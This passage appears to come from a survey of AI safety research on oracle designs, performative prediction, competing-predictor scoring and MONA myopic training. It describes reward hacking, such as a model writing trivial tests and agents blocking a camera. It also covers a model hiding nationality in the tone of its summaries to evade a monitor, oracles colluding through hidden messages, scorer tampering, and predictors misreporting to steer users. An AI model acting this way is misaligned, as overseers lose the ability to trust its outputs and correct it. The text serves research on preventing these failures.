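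The objection matters for predicting share prices but hardly at all for predicting whether a chemical binds to a protein. Sometimes a forecast that assumes no one will read it is the useful one, as when city officials deciding whether to evacuate want to know what will happen if nobody receives a warning.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a predictive system called Scientist AI, recommends questions of this kind. It also proposes that a second copy of the system estimate whether showing people the answer would do harm, without changing the answer. The paper warns that if an imagined situation contradicts the system's training data, any probability could count as correct. Random erasures avoid this problem because the imagined situation sometimes happens.

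### What an erasure costs

The automatic system can reward only what it can measure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if, whenever an answer is erased unread, someone still tests the treatment and the result reaches the scoring system.

Erasures are also the oracle's only source of training data. With one erasure per 100 questions, it takes 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 scored examples. More frequent erasures would speed up training but deprive people of more answers. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe the process as potentially expensive and time-consuming, and add that it gives up some chances to learn useful information.

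The scored examples are chosen at random, so they are a fair sample of all the questions. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the design as a form of supervised learning (training a system to match known correct answers) that never stops. Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains the advantage of picking the examples after the system has answered. If the system cannot predict which cases will be scored, it cannot treat them differently, so good behaviour on those cases should carry over to the others.

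This is less reassuring about rare failures. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful and one in 100 goes to the scoring system. A million questions then produce about 100 harmful answers, of which the system scores one and people read the other 99.

### Asking a second oracle

After an erasure, the investor still wants her forecast, but Armstrong and O'Rourke insist that she not ask another oracle. If the first oracle predicts that she will, it forecasts a world in which she reads the other oracle's answer.

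The rule from the company experiment, again with a base profit of 6, shows how this distorts the forecast. People consult Oracle A, and turn to Oracle B only if an erasure hides A's answer. Each answer has a 1% chance of being erased. There is no third oracle, so B predicts 6, as before. A earns a reward only when its own answer is hidden, and in 99% of those cases the public reads B's 6 and the company earns 7.8. A's best answer is therefore 0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6, or about 7.78. When people read that number, as they usually do, the profit rises to about 8.87. Adding more oracles to the queue would move A's forecast towards 10.5, the only forecast that comes true when people read it.

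The online post *What is the risk of asking a counterfactual oracle a …* challenges the ban with a case in which asking again does no harm. Somebody will succeed at a task unless an oracle tells them that they will fail. B earns a reward only if both answers stay hidden, and the person succeeds in that case, so B predicts success. A predicts success too, because the person succeeds whether they read B's answer or nothing. The reasoning is sound for this case, where a forecast of success doesn't change the outcome, but in the company example almost every forecast changes the profit. The post also notes that re-asking a fixed number of times has little point, because the designers could have adjusted the erasure probability instead.

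A ban would be hard to enforce. Rubi and Johannes expect that operators who want every answer will ask again in different words, and that information about a hidden forecast can leak through related questions. In another example, OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. An erasure at one company doesn't hide the other's forecast, so each oracle predicts a market that is reacting to the other oracle's forecast. The two oracles can then converge on a self-fulfilling forecast. A shared random draw could hide both forecasts at once, but the companies would have to agree to use it.

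Rubi and Johannes also consider asking the oracle about a world where it doesn't exist. People in that world would want an oracle and might build another one, whose forecast would affect events. A world where nobody can build oracles avoids this, but it may differ too much from ours to be useful, and designers have no examples from such a world to train the oracle on. A more modest option is to imagine a world where a simple program with fixed probabilities has replaced the oracle.

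Oracles might also help one another deliberately. Each could use the last digits of its forecast to hide plans for a machine that would give the other maximum reward. An oracle gains nothing from its own plans, because its reward is 0 when people read its forecast. But it gains if an erasure hides its forecast while people read the other oracle's plans and build the machine. An oracle that treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar oracle will do might therefore include the plans. The machine would have to be working before the automatic system scored the forecast, so the scheme is less likely to succeed on short-term questions.

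### Tampering with the automatic scorer

All of this assumes the oracle can't manipulate the scoring system. Wei Dai at first thought a simple enough scorer would be safe. It would keep the oracle's answer in protected memory, obtain the correct value independently and measure the distance between the two. In the comments, Alex Turner objected that the scorer is a physical machine that the oracle might affect. He thought making the scorer hard to hack runs into the same problems as making a box hard to escape.

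Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks by small corrections, would not push the oracle towards hacking the scoring machine. He thought the danger lay in the goal the trained network ends up with. Wei Dai then worked out what goal the designers would need. A network's goal might be to reduce the true distance between its answer and the correct value, or to reduce the number the scoring machine records. Networks with these two goals behave identically until tampering becomes possible, much like BoMAI's two models of its reward.

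Even the network that tries to minimize the true distance isn't safe, because it could break out of its box and change the correct value, for example by moving the share price. The designers need a network that tries to be accurate but acts as though it can't influence the price, even if it has found a way to. Wei Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and was unsure whether training could produce it.

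Wei Dai also listed dangers other than hacking the scorer. An oracle that foresees a hostile government or AI seizing control of the scoring system may give whatever answers the new controller will reward. An oracle that can only approximate human behaviour might predict something like a person with inhuman values. He therefore thought it wrong or misleading to call the two designs "both safe and useful", as Armstrong and O'Rourke did. The criticism seems fair, because their argument covers only an oracle that already pursues the intended reward.

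### Choosing from a short list

The low-bandwidth oracle may still have an incentive to get itself released, but none of its possible answers would achieve this. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's proposal, the designers write a list of allowed answers, which can be as short as "yes" and "no", and the oracle picks one. For more general questions, the designers might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter answers.

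Nobody knows how long an answer can safely be. An online post, *A BOXED AI*, offers rough limits in bits, where one bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice. If neither of two possible answers is dangerous, at least 1 bit is safe. The post bases its upper limit on a role-play game in which the gatekeeper gave in after a conversation of about 14,000 words, or 140,000 bits at roughly 10 bits per word. This range is far too wide to help a designer choose a limit. The upper figure also comes from a single conversation, and a much shorter message might have worked.

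Unlike the counterfactual oracle, the low-bandwidth oracle gets its reward after people have read its answer and acted on it. Suppose it has to name which of 32 companies' shares will do best over the next week. If the company it names finishes in position r, the reward

R = (32 − r) ÷ 31

is 1 for the best performer and 0 for the worst.

Because investors read the answer, the oracle may cause the result it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer doesn't depend on whether the oracle answers. Suppose that, with no forecast, Company X would rise by 8% and every other company by 5% or less. If a mention by the oracle adds 1 percentage point, X is still the best choice. If it adds 10 points, the oracle can name a company that would have risen by 5% and make it the winner with a 15% rise. A short list of possible answers limits the oracle's options but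 doesn't stop it from deciding the outcome.

People can also score the answer by their own judgement, which allows questions with no obvious correct answer. To find the most promising research project on a list, they could fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out than the random one.

### Safe halves of an unsafe message

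Suppose the designers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle chooses from 32 messages that the designers consider safe, but together they produce one of 1,024 possible messages that nobody has checked. One of these might persuade the reader to release both oracles.

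Armstrong and O'Rourke consider it safe to split an answer between two oracles if people can verify the first half by itself. People then run the first oracle, reward it and shut it down before starting the second, so the first has nothing left to gain from the combined message. If people cannot judge the first half until they have the second, neither oracle has received its reward when somebody reads the whole message, and each can gain by supplying its part of a dangerous one. For the same reason, a single oracle's reward must end with each answer. The method therefore suits questions that break into small parts that people can check one at a time, but it cannot handle questions whose answers make sense only as a whole.

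### Questions worth asking

In a 2019 online post titled *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for safe and useful questions to put to either design. He announced the winners the following year in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* and gave Wei Dai the prize for the counterfactual oracle. Wei Dai's main idea was to ask what people would have produced if they had done the work themselves. For example, the oracle could predict the most highly rated posts on an AI safety forum over some future period. If an erasure hides its answer, people write their posts as usual, and a program scores the prediction by its similarity to them. Otherwise, researchers can read the predicted posts before anyone has written them. The scoring program would need to be simple, because the oracle might find text that fools a more sophisticated one.

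The contestant cousin_it suggested asking for a message from one's future self. If the oracle's answer is erased unread, people commit to waiting a week and then writing down whatever would have been most useful to know. He also received $150 for noticing a danger in this. Next week's message could include a prediction of the message from the week after, and so on, so a chain of oracles could carry information back from decades ahead. If a hostile AI gains power at any point in that future, it can write the message, and honest oracles will pass it back to the present. The hostile AI would have to be willing to give something up in its own world to gain power in another, where the erasure never happened.

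In the discussion on *Contest*, cousin_it accepted a partial remedy. Whenever an erasure hides a forecast that looks N days ahead, everyone stops using oracles for N days. This breaks the chain, but a hostile AI that arises within those N days could still write the message. Contestants also discussed using oracles to warn of disasters. The scoring system cannot reward a correct forecast of a disaster that destroys the system itself, so a forecast of no disaster might give people a false sense of security.

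Two contestants shared the prize for the low-bandwidth oracle. William_S proposed listing possible criticisms of a plan for building a safe AI and having the oracle choose the one most worth pursuing. People would spend equal time on its choice and on another criticism picked at random, and reward the oracle if its choice proved more useful. Wei Dai proposed asking where to find evidence of the most serious crime in progress or in preparation. The oracle would give map coordinates and a type of place to look, such as a basement or a browser history. But singling out one square metre of the Earth's surface takes about 49 bits, far more than the 5 bits in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example.

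Low-bandwidth oracles also face a milder form of the danger from a future hostile AI. Suppose people ask an oracle which course of action would have the best consequences, and plan to reward it later according to how well things turn out. If one option would prevent a hostile AI from taking power, the oracle may get more reward by recommending a different one, because the hostile AI could then give it the maximum.

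Another entrant, sandfort, suggested combining the two designs. Each oracle would choose from a short list but be rewarded only if an erasure occurred, and people would run many of them in sequence, stopping at the first erasure. With 5 bits and a 1% chance of erasure per oracle, twenty oracles would deliver a complete 100-bit message about 82% of the time. Short answers would then no longer protect the reader, because nobody would have checked the combined message, and safety would again depend on erasure.

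## Predictions that change the outcome, and a rival predictor as a remedy

A counterfactual oracle's forecast can turn out wrong once somebody reads it. To make a forecast that holds after people read it, an oracle has to account for the forecast's own influence. Researchers call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a published inflation forecast affects what people buy, which affects inflation.

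A forecast is self-consistent if it comes true when people have read it. For the company with a base profit of 6, a public forecast of o leads to a profit of 4.2 + 0.6o, so the self-consistent forecast satisfies

o = 4.2 + 0.6o,

which gives o = 10.5. Anyone who starts from 6 and keeps publishing the latest profit as the next forecast will close in on this number. Mathematicians call a self-consistent answer a fixed point.

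### No right answer, or several

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a forecast's influence with a function f. If the forecaster announces the probability p, the event happens with probability f(p), and p is self-consistent when f(p) = p. At least one self-consistent forecast exists if f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the event's probability jump. Exactly one exists if the event's probability always moves by no more than some fixed fraction, less than 1, of the change in the forecast. For the company, that fraction is 0.6.

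If the outcome can change abruptly as the forecast changes, there may be no correct forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half therefore leads to few infections, and any other forecast leads to many.

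There can also be several right answers. Suppose a bank fails with probability 0.05 if its customers think failure unlikely, and with probability 0.99 if they think it likely. Either number is a correct forecast if customers believe it. Let the score be −(p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of failure and y is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. A correct forecast has an expected score of −p(1 − p), which is −0.0475 for 0.05 and −0.0099 for 0.99. A forecaster that takes its own influence into account when maximizing its score will therefore announce 0.99, making failure almost certain.

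The forecast of 0.99 is accurate and the scoring rule is proper, but the rule gives a higher score, on average, when the outcome is nearly certain. Hudson (2025) notes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that all strictly proper rules (those under which only reporting the true belief maximizes the expected score) do this. Hudson repeats a warning from earlier work that "a dead human is more predictable than a live one", which describes where the incentive could lead in the worst case.

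### Oracles that ignore their own influence

Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores every connection between its answer and the world it is predicting. A blind oracle treats the bank's chance of failure as a fact to estimate, so it has no reason to steer the customers. It may still reach a self-consistent forecast. A sophisticated blind oracle could notice that the world contains a system like itself, model that system's forecast, find another such system inside the model, and continue until the answers settle. Nobody knows which answer it would settle on, but it wouldn't have chosen that answer to improve its score.

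Myopia removes part of the incentive to steer. An oracle that maximizes its lifetime total of accurate answers would benefit from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimizes its total error would benefit if people stopped asking. Either might distort a forecast to influence later questions, which a myopic oracle would not do. But the bank's failure happens within a single episode, so a forecaster that optimizes only this one score still favors 0.99 over 0.05. Myopia also gives less protection if the oracle treats its own choice as evidence of what its past and future copies choose, as the agent that refrained from pressing the button did.

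Rubi and Johannes offer one reason to hope that self-consistent forecasts would usually be tolerable. A forecast influences the world through people's reactions, and people who read that an action will hurt them tend not to take it. The bank run is an exception, because each customer who withdraws money is acting sensibly, given what the others are about to do. Another is a stock market in which everyone sells because everyone expects a fall.

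Ordinary training doesn't select for blindness either. Historical records contain no cases in which the oracle's own forecast changed the result, so a network that ignores its influence and one that weighs it make the same predictions in training and receive the same corrections. Their predictions differ only after release. Suppose that announcing an 80% chance makes the chance 80%, and announcing 30% makes it 30%. An oracle that maximises its expected score announces 80%. For one that reports its estimates truthfully, either announcement would do, so it needs some other way to choose.

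Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect truthful reporting, because it takes less computation. A truthful oracle and one that maximises its score must both estimate the probabilities, but the second must also work out what to announce. The argument is modest, and they still consider full blindness unlikely by default and know of no training method that makes it more likely. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson adds that selection outside training could favour influence too. For example, if customers keep the forecasting services with the best records, a service that makes its forecasts come true may outlast one that only predicts well.

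### How far a better scoring rule can help

In the bank example the best-scoring forecast was at least accurate, but it usually isn't when every small change in the forecast shifts the outcome. Suppose a forecast of p makes the event's probability 0.2 + 0.5p. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.4, with an expected score of −0.24. A forecast of 0 has a better expected score, −0.2, even though it calls the event impossible when its probability is 0.2.

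The expected score still combines a penalty for inaccuracy with a penalty for an uncertain outcome, but the forecast now affects both:

−(p − f(p))² − f(p)(1 − f(p)).

Starting from a self-consistent forecast, a small shift of size d worsens the first term in proportion to d² but changes the second in proportion to d. When d is small enough, a shift in one direction therefore improves the second term more than it worsens the first. The exceptions are a forecast that has no influence and a probability of exactly one half, where uncertainty peaks and a small shift hardly changes it.

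Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is the normal case. For any sufficiently smooth, strictly proper scoring rule, if f is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1 earns the best score. They also prove that, under the quadratic score with two outcomes, the announced probability p differs from the true one by at most L × |p − ½|, where L is the steepest rate at which the true probability changes with the forecast. If L is 0.2, the error is at most 10 percentage points.

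For two outcomes, designers who know L can make the error as small as they like by choosing another proper rule, but the stakes become very uneven. The rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct makes accuracy near a probability of two thirds exponentially more important than accuracy near one half, and they prove that every rule with such a guarantee has a similar defect. A human expert might stand to win millions of dollars near two thirds and a few cents near one half. The rule also leaves the forecaster with a preference among self-consistent answers, so it would not stop the bank's forecaster from choosing to predict failure. For three or more outcomes, no proper rule can push the worst error below a certain size, which grows at least in proportion to L when L is small.

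To see how large the errors might be, they simulated forecasts over five outcomes under the quadratic score, with 1,000 randomly drawn linear influences. In the 948 runs that finished, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the five probabilities it produced was 0.10. Because the influences were random, this figure is weak evidence about real markets or banks, but it shows that sizeable errors can occur without a specially contrived case. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already found that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation in a narrower model with two outcomes. It also found that a simple class of rules did deter manipulation in a model that included audits.

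Designers can instead change what the forecaster optimises. In one scheme, they record what happened under the last forecast, treat those results as fixed while they fit the next one, and repeat. This process moved the company's forecast from 6 to 7.8 and on towards 10.5, and under suitable conditions it ends at a self-consistent answer. For the bank, the answer depends on the starting point. A forecaster first fitted in calm times learns 0.05 and stays there, because nothing in the procedure rewards it for moving the customers to 0.99. Oesterheld and colleagues think the lack of such a reward could make the scheme safer, though a forecaster first fitted in a panic would also stay at 0.99.

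Boeken and colleagues propose removing the penalty for uncertainty from the score. An accurate forecast then has an expected penalty of zero however uncertain the outcome is, so the bank's forecaster is indifferent between its two answers. The scorers don't know the true probability, but they can estimate the uncertainty penalty from two or more outcomes under the same forecast. The method therefore suits forecasts of traffic on a busy road better than forecasts of whether a particular bank will fail.

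### Forecasts for each possible action

A forecast often affects the outcome only because somebody acts on it. The forecaster can then say what will happen under each action and leave the choice to the reader. In the Covid example, the answer "many infections without distancing, few with it" stays correct whatever the officials do. Suppose designers know only which things can influence which. Boeken and colleagues prove that the designers can then be sure a correct answer exists if and only if the forecast can influence the outcome only through the action.

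However, conditional forecasts give a lone predictor a new way to steer the user's choice: it can misdescribe an action that the user will then not take. Suppose the user wants success, and action A succeeds with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.1. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecast has an expected score of −0.24 if the user takes A and −0.09 if the user takes B. If the predictor instead announces 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the user takes B and the predictor's expected score rises by 0.15. The forecast for B is accurate, and nobody tests the false forecast for A.

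Hudson gives a medical version. An intensive-care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the care and a 20% risk with it. A predictor that gives a single number scores best by announcing exactly 70%, so the unit withholds the care and the risk stays at 90%. A predictor that gives one forecast for each treatment scores best by reporting 90% without the care and something even higher with it, so the unit again withholds the care.

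Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem has no solution when there is one predictor, the user always takes the action that looks best, and the scoring rule is symmetric, meaning it treats all outcomes alike, whether good or bad. Under these conditions, no scoring rule can guarantee that the user takes the action that is actually best.

Each known way around this gives up one of the conditions. The user can sometimes act at random and divide the score by the probability of the action taken, so that a forecast for an action with a 1% chance counts 100 times as much. This rewards honest forecasts, but only if the user will actually take every action occasionally, including the terrible ones. The user can instead reward the predictor according to how good the outcome is. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a small bonus for accuracy doesn't worsen the choice of action, provided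 the bonus is smaller than the gap in value between any two actions. Hudson objects that rewarding good outcomes requires people to write down the value of every outcome, which is one of the problems oracles were meant to avoid.

### Paying a predictor for beating its rival

Hudson's solution keeps the symmetric rule and the free choice of action, and adds a second predictor. Both predictors forecast the outcome of every action, and each receives its own score minus the other's. With more than two predictors, each receives its own score minus the average of the others' scores.

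Suppose the rival in the example truthfully reports 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B, while the first predictor again falsely reports 0.05 for A. If the user takes B, both have forecast 0.1, so their scores cancel. If the user takes A, the first predictor's expected score is −0.5425 and the rival's is −0.24, so the first predictor loses by 0.3025. Neither predictor now has an incentive to steer the user toward B for its lower uncertainty, because that raises both scores equally.

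Which of the two happens depends on how the user handles conflicting reports. Under Hudson's main rule, the user counts only the most favourable forecast for each action. The user assigns 0.6 to A and 0.1 to B and takes A, and the liar loses 0.3025 for certain. Exaggerating B fails as well. A predictor that reports 0.7 for B gets the user to take B, but loses 0.36 to a rival that reported 0.1.

Hudson's theorem covers the cases where neither predictor is truthful to begin with. It concerns equilibria, which are sets of reports where no predictor can improve its expected score by changing only its own report. With two predictors, each can guarantee itself a score of 0 by copying the other, and their scores always add up to 0, so in equilibrium both expect 0. The proof then rules out equilibria containing lies that would mislead the user.

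- If both talk A down to 0.05, one of them can switch to the truth. The user now credits A with 0.6 and takes it, and the truthful predictor gains 0.3025.
- If both talk B up to 0.9, one of them can switch to 0.1. The other's 0.9 still counts, so the user still takes B, and the truthful predictor gains 0.64.

Since somebody could gain, neither situation is an equilibrium. In general, with two or more predictors who know the true probabilities, the user takes the best action in every equilibrium, and every predictor truthfully reports that action's likely outcome. Hudson also proves that a symmetric scoring rule can achieve this only if it rewards each predictor by the difference between the scores, apart from an added amount that depends only on the others' reports. Training several models for accuracy is therefore unlikely to create incentives for honesty by accident.

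The guarantee is weaker for actions the user doesn't take. In the example, a predictor can announce anything below 0.6 for B without penalty. Lies about a close second choice are riskier. Suppose B succeeds with probability 0.5 and one predictor announces 0.1. Its rival can announce 0.61, which makes the user take B, and gain about 0.15 because 0.61 is much closer to the truth than 0.1. A user who wants honest forecasts for several actions can also choose at random among the acceptable ones, without ever risking a disastrous one.

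People may find it hard to ignore the less favourable of two conflicting forecasts. Hudson shows that averaging the forecasts also works with two predictors, under a mild condition on the user's preferences, but it can fail with three. Suppose option A would succeed with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.55, and all three predictors report 0 for A and 0.55 for B. A single predictor can raise the average for A to at most 0.33, by reporting 1, and lower the average for B to no less than 0.37, by reporting 0. The user still chooses B, so no predictor gains by telling the truth about A. The preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proves that averaging works for larger groups if predictors can change their reports together, since the others could then jointly expose a liar.

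The list of actions also has to be detailed enough that the predictor can't influence choices left open. If someone is choosing only a restaurant, for example, a forecast of a disappointing meal might lead them to order something cheap. More detailed descriptions reduce this problem but produce a huge number of actions. Hudson proposes splitting the actions into two halves, asking for forecasts of what would happen if the search continued in each, keeping the better half, and repeating. Ten such comparisons are enough to narrow 1,024 actions to one.

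### Training on the difference in scores

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial problem with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user tended to take the actions that looked best. Hudson deliberately let training adjust the predictor based on its effect on the user's choice as well as its accuracy.

The predictor trained on its own score alone became the most accurate of all about whichever action the user took. Its accuracy across all actions rose briefly and then dropped sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. Its false forecasts reinforced themselves, because the less accurate the forecast for an action became, the more the predictor gained by keeping the user away from that action. Predictors trained on the difference in scores grew more accurate about all the actions, and the user's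 results kept improving.

Hudson built one rival as an exact copy of the predictor and another from the same network with different parts switched off at random, so that the two forecasts differed slightly. In a second experiment, with predictors that had already learned to manipulate, the slightly different rival removed the manipulation faster and more completely than the exact copy. The exact copy did about as well as training that ignored the forecast's effect on the user.

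That last result occurs because two identical forecasts always score the same, so neither predictor gains from a change of action, and training no longer pushes it to bring one about. But in this experiment, Hudson had deliberately included the calculation that created the push, and a designer could have removed it. The joint score would matter more for a capable model that worked out by itself how to steer its user, which these networks were too simple to do.

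### Rivals who know different things

The theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. A badly informed rival does much less to discourage steering. Suppose the rival knows nothing and announces 0.5 for both actions, which gives it a score of −0.25 whatever happens, and the user averages the forecasts. If the informed predictor is honest, A averages 0.55 and B averages 0.3, so the user takes A and the predictor expects to win by 0.01. If it lowers its forecast for A to 0.05, A averages 0.275, so the user takes B and the predictor expects to win by 0.16. Because the rival's score is constant, subtracting it leaves the incentive to steer as strong as it was for the lone predictor.

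Hudson considers this less worrying when both predictors are part of the same model. The networks with slightly different forecasts did not become dishonest. Identical copies share their information, but they could still weaken the incentive to report honestly if each realises that the other will always report what it reports, because each then expects a difference of 0 whether it lies or not. The proof requires each predictor to treat its rival's report as fixed, and it does not consider agreements between the two to misreport.

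Subtracting the rival's score also doesn't stop a predictor from influencing the outcome by means other than its answers. Once two predictors have committed to different forecasts, each would gain by making its own come true, if it could do anything besides answer questions. Hudson's theorem also covers only the score for one decision. A predictor that cared about later decisions might accept a loss of 0.3025 today to influence what the user does next, so a rival can supplement a short horizon but cannot replace it.

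## Training neural networks for short horizons, and chaining their answers

Even with a rival predictor, Hudson's approach requires a model whose goals concern only the current decision. BoMAI's designers could write that limit into the agent's definition, but developers of a neural network can only choose the rewards they train it on and hope that short-term rewards produce short-term goals.

### Scoring one step at a time

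In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for everything that follows it in the episode. Write r(i) for the reward at step i, T for the last step, and γ for a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training favours the action at step i with the highest expected value of

r(i) + γ r(i+1) + γ² r(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i) r(T).

An agent trained this way learns to plan ahead, and it can also learn to prepare a reward hack several steps in advance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call a hack "multi-step" if it needs at least two steps that earn the reward together but not separately. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training then favours the action with the highest

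r_I(i) + r_A(i),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Later rewards drop out of the sum, so any foresight has to come from the overseer.

Suppose an agent can begin a task with a clear, useful step or with one that sets up a hack. The clear step gives a reward of 0.5 now, including the overseer's approval, and leads to 0.6 later. The other step looks slightly odd to the overseer and gives 0.4 now, but leads to 1.0 later. Without a discount, ordinary training favors the hack, by 1.4 to 1.1. MONA favors the clear step because it counts only the immediate rewards, 0.5 and 0.4. A discount alone would have to be severe to have the same effect, with γ below 0.25.

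In this example, what prevents the hack is that its first step looks a little worse to the overseer than honest work, even though the overseer doesn't detect the hack itself.

Developers can split the record of each episode into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and then train as usual. Farquhar and colleagues analyse the result with the kind of causal diagram that Everitt and colleagues used for oracles. They prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any later state or reward. The agent still has an incentive to control its current approval, for example by misleading the person who gives it.

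### Three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on two tasks with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and in one small simulated world. All three allow a hack that takes more than one step. In the language tasks, ordinary training and MONA used the same reward for each step. They differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, which earned reward for passing those tests. A second language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not instructed to check whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training updates, the ordinary agent was cheating. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and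 passed every test. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list.

Across ten runs of each method, MONA earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The setting was somewhat artificial because Gemini already programmed well, so the prompt told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it.

Trivial tests can be correct, so it isn't obvious why the model trained with MONA avoided them. The podcaster Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, who worked on the paper, about this. Lindner thought the scoring model probably gave thorough tests slightly higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. If it had scored both kinds equally, he would have expected the trained model to keep writing the kind of tests it wrote at the start, since nothing in the training would push it towards trivial ones. That is a weaker protection,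 because some models might find trivial tests the easiest to write.

In the second task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it after reading only its own summary. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that the "correct" decision matched the applicant's nationality every time (Welsh applicants accepted, English ones rejected) but matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was

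0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The ordinary agent scored higher than this while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was listed as Welsh, the agent praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio", but when she was listed as English, it warned that she had very little disposable income. Changing only the nationality in the applications greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score, which confirms that its decisions depended on nationality. The same change made no difference to the MONA agent, which scored about as well as possible without nationality.

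The agent might have hidden what it was doing even without the monitor's penalty. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, and it still conveyed nationality only through tone. They think Gemini already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. A monitor that looks for explicit statements may therefore miss hidden reasoning even in a model that nobody has trained against a monitor.

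The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 by 4 grid where an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent should earn only one point. The agent can hack this by pushing one box in front of the camera and then putting both boxes in the hole. In this environment, Farquhar and colleagues could vary how many steps ahead the agent planned. An agent that planned one step ahead, with accurate approval, pushed in a single box. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. If blocking the camera took more boxes, agents could plan further ahead before they started hacking, but designers of real systems won't know how many steps a hack takes.

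One set of runs also started from an agent that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed this behavior, so the method does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already solved the task in the intended way. Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to it and found that moderately poor approval could still work with a suitable horizon. This is useful evidence about careless overseers, but weaker evidence about the overseers MONA is meant to help, who don't know what a good solution looks like.

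Farquhar and colleagues also tested MONA on two agents bidding against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. Under ordinary training, the agents tried several ways of coordinating but settled on competitive bidding, as they did under MONA. Because ordinary training did not produce the expected hack, the comparison gave no evidence about MONA's effect on groups of agents.

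### Approval that depends on outcomes

An overseer who wants to rate a step accurately might let a copy of the system finish the task and then use the final score as approval for the step. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan summaries. A copy of the model that training did not change read each summary and made a decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, because this led the copy to the "correct" decision. The approval therefore rewarded the hack, which returned even though each step was still trained separately.

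They arrange the ways of producing approval from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer rates a step | What limits it or goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Asks whether the step would help the overseer finish the task personally | The agent can't learn plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step will be, without watching what the agent does next | The agent can learn only plans whose value the overseer can see |
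| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Traders may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the score | The agent gains by nudging the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

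Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right choice for most purposes. An overseer can often recognise a good plan without being able to invent it, so the agent can do somewhat better than its overseer.

Filan described the kind of overseer for whom this fails, one who can foresee a good result but not the bad way of reaching it. For instance, an AI proposes a new corporate structure, and its overseer correctly predicts large profits without realising that they will come from fraud. An overseer who saw nothing promising in the first step of a hack wouldn't reward it, and one who understood the whole hack would reject it. Lindner replied that he found it hard to think of convincing cases, apart from prediction markets. Filan then suggested that an AI might hand the work to another program or company, which the overseer might trust to meet its target without knowing how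 it would do so. People delegate work this way all the time, so the case doesn't seem far-fetched.

Designers could also ask a second AI to criticise each proposed step before the overseer rates it, a role debate might play.

There is little independent evidence on how MONA works with imperfect approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, first checked the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released. With PPO, a common training algorithm, the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent hacked in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures come from the original runs, so they aren't a replication.

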